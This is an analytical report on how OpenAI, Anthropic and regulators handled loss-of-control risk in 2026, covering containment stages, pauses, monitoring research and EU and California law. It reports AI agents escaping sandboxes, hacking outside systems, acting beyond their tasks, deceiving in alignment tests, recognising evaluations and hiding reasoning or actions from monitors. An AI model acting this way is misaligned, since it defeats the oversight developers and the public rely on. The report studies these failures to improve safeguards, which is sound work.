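The veto is a real change, because OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework, whereas one unconvinced reviewer can stop a run under the guidelines. But every reviewer named works for OpenAI, and most are responsible for research. They also need a standard for deciding when to use the veto, and the company was still working out what a rigorous safety case would contain.

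The automatic pause fills a gap in the August rules, which depended on someone responding to an alert. Tracing a model's output may be the most important of the four measures for loss of control, since stopping a model does not fix flaws it has already passed on to its successor. OpenAI presented all of this as early guidance that it had begun to put into practice and expected to revise.

### Three stages from training to release

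OpenAI brought these measures together on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divided the handling of a model into three stages, each with different safeguards, as 日本時事新聞 describes in detail.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, workplace chat, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
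| External deployment | In products for people and organizations outside | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

The research stage has the strictest containment because, in OpenAI's view, developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Models at this stage have not finished safety training, and researchers sometimes run them at very large scale. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem. Three barriers surround each task: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the task from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that keeps the whole cluster off the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models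 try to break out. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work.

OpenAI built a central off switch for other emergencies. Its *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research task in which a model runs and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If the system itself fails, the models also stop.

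This stop button is much better than anything the early frameworks described, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to use it. Under the August rules, the alert and the decision could take an hour, so shortening the last step makes little difference unless the earlier ones become faster or automatic.

OpenAI called the move from research to internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before this move, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past coding work. It installs the same misuse classifiers that it uses for the public. Employees who use its coding assistant, Codex, must normally switch on an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them. The company also monitors all internal use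 of frontier models, especially for confidential data leaving the company.

Loosening containment as trust grows makes sense, and a coding assistant needs access to code to be useful. But the model gains access to the company's code just as OpenAI removes the strongest barriers. OpenAI then relies much more on its alignment tests having been right, and on monitors to detect if they were wrong.

### Anthropic, Google and a government tester

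Anthropic did not think it needed the same measures. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company maintained in August that its safety guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. According to the same article, every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents, so Anthropic's claim is hard to accept without more evidence.

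Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies provide for some of the same safeguards, including AI analysis of development logs at Anthropic and approval of high-risk internal uses at Google DeepMind.

The two companies assess their risks periodically, while OpenAI's alert rule works in minutes. A periodic review may reveal that reviewers have gradually fallen behind or that exceptions have piled up, which no single alert would show, but it won't stop a model that is misbehaving today.

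The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to apply similar measures to its own work. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and said that before resuming them it would tighten control of internet access, monitor the tests live, and reassess their design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its work.

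AISI therefore had a published list of restart conditions, which Anthropic's early policy lacked for its most dangerous models. The conditions specified measures to install rather than results to achieve. This makes compliance easier to check, but the approach only works if the list includes the right measures.

### What monitors can still see

Most of these rules assume that a monitor will notice when a model does something wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

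*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Developers can also damage their monitors by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed its shortcuts openly much less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

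This makes it hard to interpret a monitor that raises no alerts. OpenAI wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger its safeguards. If a company's models stop triggering safeguards, it will need some independent way to tell whether they are behaving well or no longer revealing what they are doing.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of AISI's tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The article also reports Anthropic's conclusion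 that the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior was low.

The 96 percent figure does not show that the model was pretending, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. It would help to know how often the same model suspects a test during real work. If it does so just as often, it can't tell tests from real work, and its behavior in tests is still a fair guide. If it rarely does, a good test result is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work.

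OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which someone actively tries to provoke bad behavior. It lists as one problem with fixed tests that models can recognize them. Monitoring real work avoids the artificial setting, but it reveals a problem only after the model has real access.

### Layers that need not be perfect

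Developers do not claim that any one of these safeguards is sufficient. OpenAI uses defense in depth, so that if one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert people in time to intervene.

Several mediocre safeguards can work well together. If a company has three safeguards that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and they fail independently, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000 harmful actions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

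The result depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. Suppose instead that whatever gets past the first safeguard has a 50 percent chance of getting past the second, and then a 50 percent chance of getting past the third. All three would then miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 in 1,000. That is 25 times as many as before, even though each safeguard might look just as good when tested alone.

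There are good reasons to expect the layers to fail together. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching could pass the alignment tests and give the monitors little to find. The layers also increasingly depend on AI. AISI describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the models share a weakness because the company trained them in similar ways, the layers that rely on them will share it too.

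Containment is more independent than some other layers. A computer with no internet connection stays isolated even if the model on it is good at passing tests, though a sufficiently capable model may find a flaw in the isolation. Containment therefore adds the most protection to safeguards that otherwise rely on judging the model's behavior, but OpenAI relaxes it for internal deployment.

### Predicting loss of control

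A better way to measure the danger would help a developer decide how much protection it needs. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, which appeared in November 2026, offers a single score for this. The score is the product of three factors:

loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

The factors cover 13 kinds of behavior, including power-seeking, cyber capability and deception. The researchers measured these behaviors with 29 sets of tasks. Because the score is the product of the three factors, it is high only when all three are high, and halving a model's ability to evade monitoring halves its score, whatever its motives.

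To test whether the score was predictive, the researchers wrote 400 contained test cases in which models pursued harmful aims while trying to avoid detection. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the aim and the monitor missed it. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, but it fell to 0.57 for individual scenarios. Capability alone did not explain the results, since GPT-5.2 had a much lower failure rate than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro.

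The score includes propensity, which ordinary capability thresholds leave out. A framework could set a threshold on such a score and use the three factors to choose a response. The study found that training and monitoring aimed at a model's particular weaknesses lowered its failure rate.

It is too early to rely on the score. The study covered only thirteen models, none of them at the frontier by the time the paper appeared. The researchers built each scenario from the same kinds of behavior that the score measures, so we would expect some correlation. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an old model by then. The test cases were simulations, so the study shows only that some tests predict the results of other tests. Nobody knows how well either kind of test would predict a real loss of control, or what score would be too high.

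### Whether these measures could answer a threshold

On September 1, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards, which covered unauthorized actions by the model as well as misuse, reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. In one sense, OpenAI thus treated a combination of alignment training, monitoring and security as an adequate response at its highest level.

The precedent is limited because it concerned cybersecurity and because OpenAI had not published a Critical standard in its framework against which outsiders could check the decision. The company also warned that monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable.

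Others have tried to say what a developer should have to show. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on whether a model tries to subvert the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue safely:

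- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke it suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- The company would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

This is stricter than the standard OpenAI applied to its long-running model, which had worked around its restrictions. OpenAI restored access after judging that the new safeguards caught the serious cases. The claims also depend on one another. A company can say that a model never attempted subversion only if it would have detected the attempt, so the evidence on monitorability affects half the claims on the list.

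OpenAI seems to agree that monitorability comes first. On November 30 it proposed that AI companies adopt shared safety checks, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold for the check or the evidence needed to pass it.

Ideally, someone outside the company would judge that evidence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent assessors have much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. They would examine at least how internal agents are monitored, what permissions those agents have, and how well aligned the models are. GovAI wants this work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. Heads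 of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting such assessors. The arrangement would help most with the weakness throughout OpenAI's rules, which let the company set the standard, gather the evidence and decide whether it has passed.

The measures could therefore be a reasonable response to a lower loss-of-control threshold, which a model crosses when it might get past basic oversight but good monitors would still catch it. They would not be enough on their own for a threshold defined by the failure of monitoring, such as Google DeepMind's old level 2. AISI's results suggest that models are moving from the first situation towards the second. In a framework that relies on monitoring, the company should explain how it will keep checking that the monitoring works, and commit to stopping if it no longer does.

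### Keeping a model inside the company

Some people would go further and not release the most capable models at all. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

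OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Anthropic is right about misalignment, because internal-only use removes most of the misuse risk but leaves the model close to the company's code and research. Internal-only use does give the company fewer settings to monitor and lets it switch the model off without interrupting any customer's business. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development, and a company that withholds a model to use it for research would use it mainly at that stage.

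"Internal use" could also mean two very different things in OpenAI's scheme. In the research stage, a model works in an isolated system without internet access, while in internal deployment it works in the company's own code and chat. A model that stays in the research stage could still do valuable work, such as proving theorems, and would be held behind the strongest barriers the company can build. Once a model starts writing the company's software, not releasing it gives little protection against the model itself.

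Withholding a model from the public also removes one way to discover flaws that tests miss. METR was more confident about Claude Opus 4.6 because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. A model that only its developer uses has no such record, and customers and independent researchers can't report what they find. Embedded assessors could partly make up for this, but a handful of them will see much less than millions of users do.

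Internal-only use is most defensible as a temporary measure, while a company finishes its safeguards or gives others time to prepare for what the model can do. During that time, the rules on internal access matter more than the decision not to release the model. OpenAI already requires safeguards for Critical models during development "irrespective of deployment plans".

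## Companies halt training and releases, August to November 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down. Over roughly the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly halted some of their training or releases. Most halts were short and none covered a whole company, but they are the best evidence so far of what developers do when they decide their safeguards are not good enough.

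### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could resume. In late July it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to better isolate its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and product work continued.

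Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company had earlier withdrawn its long-running model from its own staff, but that restricted the model's use, not its training.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. On August 18 it said it would first use smaller training runs and tests to study the model's behavior, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on August 28, about a month after the pause began, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

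The explanation for the restart mostly concerned the security of the training environment, which is easier to improve by a given date than alignment. OpenAI also published results showing that Astra respected restrictions much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the large run was for future versions of Astra, and good behavior in one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

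By then OpenAI had another reason to go slowly. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. A model is Critical in this category if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal.

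OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

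The evidence was stronger by September 1. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI designated Astra Critical, making it the first model to receive that rating.

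In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In tests using requests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still didn't refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also used classifiers, set stricter limits for risky accounts, and restricted the most advanced functions to a small group of approved testers.

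OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI had not decided that Astra was Critical, and when it did decide, it considered the safeguards adequate. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, which is the one situation where the rule plainly requires a full halt.

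OpenAI was more cautious than that reading required, because it restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule the level out. These restrictions were a considerably greater burden than the sabotage report Anthropic wrote when it faced a similar doubt about Opus 4.6. But OpenAI continued some development of Astra while the question was open.

### Anthropic discloses a pause of its own

Around September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work after its models took unauthorized actions on real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused training of unreleased models in the riskier reinforcement learning environments (settings where a model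 attempts tasks and receives rewards).

Anthropic said it needed the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the monitoring tools.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic built a system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers had moved to security work, starting in April. Mills and Sabin add that product teams paused new features, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before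 returning to its old job. This last rule is useful because it gives people who would rather build products a reason to finish the security work.

In mid-August, Anthropic had said that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Its own pause followed incidents disclosed in July and lasted several weeks, so it was probably still under way, or had only just ended, when the company said this. The claim may have been true in a narrow sense but would still have misled anyone who relied on it, since Anthropic had argued that advancing capabilities gave it no immediate need to pause, and it paused because of incidents.

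### The September 20 shutdown failure

On September 20, more than a month after OpenAI resumed training, another agent in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have and contacted an outside chatbot. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human review followed three minutes later. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both report that the automatic shutdown failed to end the run. Staff ended it themselves about two and a half hours later, roughly five times as long as OpenAI's August rules allowed.

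OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the one in July, and a few queries to a chatbot are fairly harmless. But a model doing something much worse would have had the same two and a half hours to act. The failure also had little to do with the hard part of the problem, because the monitor had caught the model and a person knew about it. The company still could not promptly stop a program on its own computers.

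OpenAI disclosed the incident on September 25 and paused again, in the broadest of its halts. According to 吴, the pause covered training and testing the newest models and any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI manager, as saying that the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had hardened its systems further.

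Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and to do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find remaining weaknesses. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. The pause therefore lasted between six days, counting from the announcement, and eleven, counting from the incident.

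In its red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. After July it had reduced the connections between its training systems and the internet, keeping a few for purposes such as logging. 凤凰网, citing OpenAI's account, reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of the services that were still connected. OpenAI patched its software, tightened the network limits and told its suppliers what it had found. It also decided not to give its most advanced models internet access during training until it judges its safeguards sufficient.

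With hindsight, OpenAI restarted too early in August. It had installed many new controls, some of them good, but later tests found weaknesses in almost everything they covered. The September conditions were better because they required the company to attack the repaired system before using it. They could still have been stricter, for example by requiring that skilled attackers fail for a set time. That would at least set a standard, whereas a developer can meet a requirement to do more red-teaming by doing any amount of it.

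The problem may not have been limited to what happened on September 20. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

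OpenAI's halt was the only one that followed from a direct test of the model's propensities. OpenAI was right to take the result seriously, because a bad result on an alignment test is much more informative than a good one. A model that recognizes a test may behave well just to pass it.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably delayed its customers by weeks rather than months. How reassuring this is depends partly on what changed between the two models. If OpenAI corrected the cause of the deception, the tests worked as intended. But if it kept adjusting the training until a model passed, the successor might only be better at passing. A test becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it both to guide training and to approve the result, so developers need some tests that they keep out of training.

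### A delay without an incident

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

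*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision to delay pretraining proactive and said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. After the summer's pauses, a pseudonymous commentator quoted by Nolan had asked the companies to slow down next time before any loss of control occurred, and Anthropic's delay fits that request.

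Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making later models more capable. Two weeks is long enough to run many tests, but not to learn how a model behaves over months of real work. The wait will be much more useful if Anthropic can extend it after a bad result.

Mowshowitz had said that a long and costly pause would prove him wrong about Anthropic. A six-week delay to one stage of training, while other research continues, probably doesn't meet that test. But January is only the earliest date, so the delay could last longer, and Lotz notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

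The table sets out the halts, with OpenAI's August measures divided into three because they ended at different times.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Restart condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first pause | Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and products | Two weeks from late July | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Training resumed; another agent got out on September 20 |
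| OpenAI, largest planned run | The incident and Astra's possible Critical rating | That run | Smaller training runs and tests | About a month, to August 28 | More evidence of alignment; new safety and security requirements | Run restarted |
| OpenAI, work on Astra | Possible Critical cybersecurity rating on August 7 | Work that lacked the new controls | Work that met them | Varied by task | Meeting the controls | OpenAI judged Astra fit for release on September 1 |
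| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorized actions by Claude models | Riskier training environments and cybersecurity tests for unreleased models | Less risky training | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes | Most training resumed |
| OpenAI, second pause | September 20 incident | Training, testing and tool use for the newest models | Red-teaming by AI agents | 6–11 days, to October 1 | Confirmed repair and more red-teaming | Training resumed without internet access |
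| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Planned October release | Work on other models | No release of this model | Company alignment standards | Successor released in November |
| Anthropic, pretraining | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Still in force in early December |
| Anthropic, releases | Weak filters against misuse | General release of new frontier models | Use of existing models | Open-ended | Better filters | Still in force in early December |

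### Whether a written threshold caused any of this

No halt followed from a written loss-of-control threshold. The restrictions on Astra came closest, because they followed from a written threshold for cybersecurity.

On August 18, OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. The threshold cannot have started the two-week pause, which began in late July, because OpenAI concluded only on the night of August 6 that Astra might be Critical. The threshold could have prolonged the slowdown, and it clearly shaped the rules for Astra.

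Critical cybersecurity could arguably count as a loss-of-control threshold, although it measures only how well a model can attack. A model that can break into well-defended systems by itself could presumably break out of its developer's too, and OpenAI named unauthorized actions by the model as one of the two routes to severe harm. But OpenAI's August statements did not invoke self-improvement, the category where its framework warns of losing control of the system.

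Anthropic had even less of a rule to follow, since in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause. It paused anyway, then delayed its next model. A company that had dropped its promise therefore stopped about as readily as one that still had a halt rule. This counts against critics who expected the promise to make the difference, and equally against the frameworks, which were supposed to tell companies when to stop.

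Companies usually halted in response to bad behavior rather than a measured ability. Three of the halts came after models had already acted against real systems or got around their restrictions, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after it behaved badly in tests. OpenAI's framework still had no threshold for escape. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by mid-August. A rule that an escape triggers a halt would be an obvious addition, but it would help only if the first escape does little damage.

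The halts are weaker evidence about missing mitigations than they seem, because the companies mostly knew what to install. The models in the July incident were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had relied on the sandbox to contain them. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it already used in its products and believed they would have prevented the attack. Isolation, monitoring and network limits are hard to engineer, but they are familiar, and a company can finish them in weeks. Nobody has yet had to halt for a danger that no known measure addresses. GPT-6.1 is perhaps the nearest case, and OpenAI moved on to another model.

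### What the halts achieved

The clearest gains are that both companies now monitor more of their training, isolate it better and allow it much less contact with the internet. OpenAI's second pause also helped outsiders. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions.

Outsiders know less about how well the repairs work. BNN Bloomberg reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

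The effect on the pace of AI progress appears to be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The estimate could easily be off by a good deal, but a small effect is plausible because other developers are continuing their work and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

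The estimate also quantifies the collective action problem that Anthropic described in February. Anthropic might fall several weeks behind its rivals while the world gains two or three days. That is a terrible trade if the purpose of a halt is to give everyone more time. But if the purpose is to avoid training a model in an insecure environment, the days gained hardly matter, and the halt's value depends on what the company fixes before January.

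OpenAI's first pause and Anthropic's came close together, and neither company is known to have used the other's as a reason to speed up. This is a little evidence of how competitors respond to a halt. But each company had its own incidents to deal with, so it is almost no evidence of what a rival would do if only one company had a reason to stop.

### Ad hoc slowing and targeted pauses

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. He told Nolan he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." He also thought companies should use the extra time to develop serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. Less than three weeks later, the September 20 incident showed that OpenAI lacked such controls.

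The complaint about verification is just as strong. OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, after training had resumed. Anthropic disclosed its own pause after most of the work had restarted. OpenAI's second pause became public while it was in force, but the company did not report until October 23 that it had ended on October 1. In each case the public had to rely on the company's account of what had stopped, and learned of the restart too late to question it. Anthropic's November delay is better in this respect because the company announced the earliest date it could end.

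The companies defend targeted pauses partly on practical grounds. OpenAI needed smaller training runs to learn how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, and it used AI agents to find flaws in its own defenses. A total halt would have stopped much of the work needed before the halt could be lifted. OpenAI also argues that models as capable as Astra should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, so a longer delay harms security as well as the company.

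This is a good argument for letting some work continue, provided the work serves safety. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research onto the new secure systems first, which fits the argument. It is much less clear why products and other capability research should be exempt, except that stopping them would be expensive. The company also decides for itself which work is dangerous enough to stop, and it has the same incentives that made the early pause promises easy to escape.

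On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It describes building smarter AI as imperative, for reasons that include scientific discovery and defense against cyber threats, but accepts limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the evolving limits, which restrain nobody until someone specifies how they would evolve, but too harsh on the safeguard requirement, which would be a real limit if someone other than the developer judged the safeguards.

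Both companies say they want pacing to depend on more than their own discretion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was time to start building tools to coordinate pacing across labs and countries. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible." Adler was asking for much the same thing, which no company can provide alone.

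## Laws and proposals that could require a halt, 2025–2026

By the end of 2026, the European Union had come closest to giving someone other than the developer the power to stop a dangerous model. Under its rules, a developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and regulators can recall a model from the market. California and New York make large developers publish safety policies and report incidents, but neither state directly requires a developer to stop. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their employees asked for stronger measures than these, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed letting governments block training.

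### The EU's rule on unacceptable risk

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could do large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how developers can meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can show compliance in other ways.

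The Code names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory therefore cannot leave loss of control out of its framework on the grounds that the science is immature, as Cohere did.

For each of the four risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do and, optionally, on its propensities. At least one tier must be one that the signatory's model has not reached. The framework must describe in general terms which mitigations each tier would require, and estimate when the signatory will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. An entry such as Google DeepMind's "future work" would probably not meet the requirement to describe mitigations, although a vague description might.

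The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or someone or something gets around the safeguards. The last possibility is especially relevant to a misaligned model.

If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the company must fix the problem before proceeding with development, release or use. In particular, it must do three things:

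1. Withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary.
2. Put further safety or security mitigations in place.
3. Identify and analyze the risks again, and make a new decision about whether they are acceptable.

If no safeguard works, the company cannot proceed, however many times it repeats this process. The Code therefore requires an indefinite halt to training and internal use as well as release, although it does not use the word "halt".

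The main weakness is that the company sets the tiers and judges its own model against them. However, by the time a model goes on the market, the company must normally give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must also explain how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models. The company should disclose changes such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

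But a model that never goes on the market may never need such a report. Samwald and colleagues require a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Before then, the company can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, unless the results show that more is needed.

The European Commission's enforcement powers, which were due to begin on August 2, 2026, have the same limitation. They include requesting information, getting access to models, and recalling them. A recall would protect customers, but the developer could still run the model in its own data centers, where much of the danger from misalignment lies.

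### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The bill's text (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

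The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

- **Publishing.** The developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate. With each new model it releases, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments.
- **Reporting.** It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
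- **Keeping its word.** It must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

None of these requires a developer to stop. A developer could announce that it had found no adequate safeguard for a model and continue anyway, unless its own framework prohibited that.

If a company's framework promises a halt, the company breaks the law by carrying on. This is an advance on the voluntary commitments made in Seoul. But the company can change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework.

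The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just large enough to face these duties, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The fine would hardly deter a company that expected a pause to set it back by weeks, though the publicity might.

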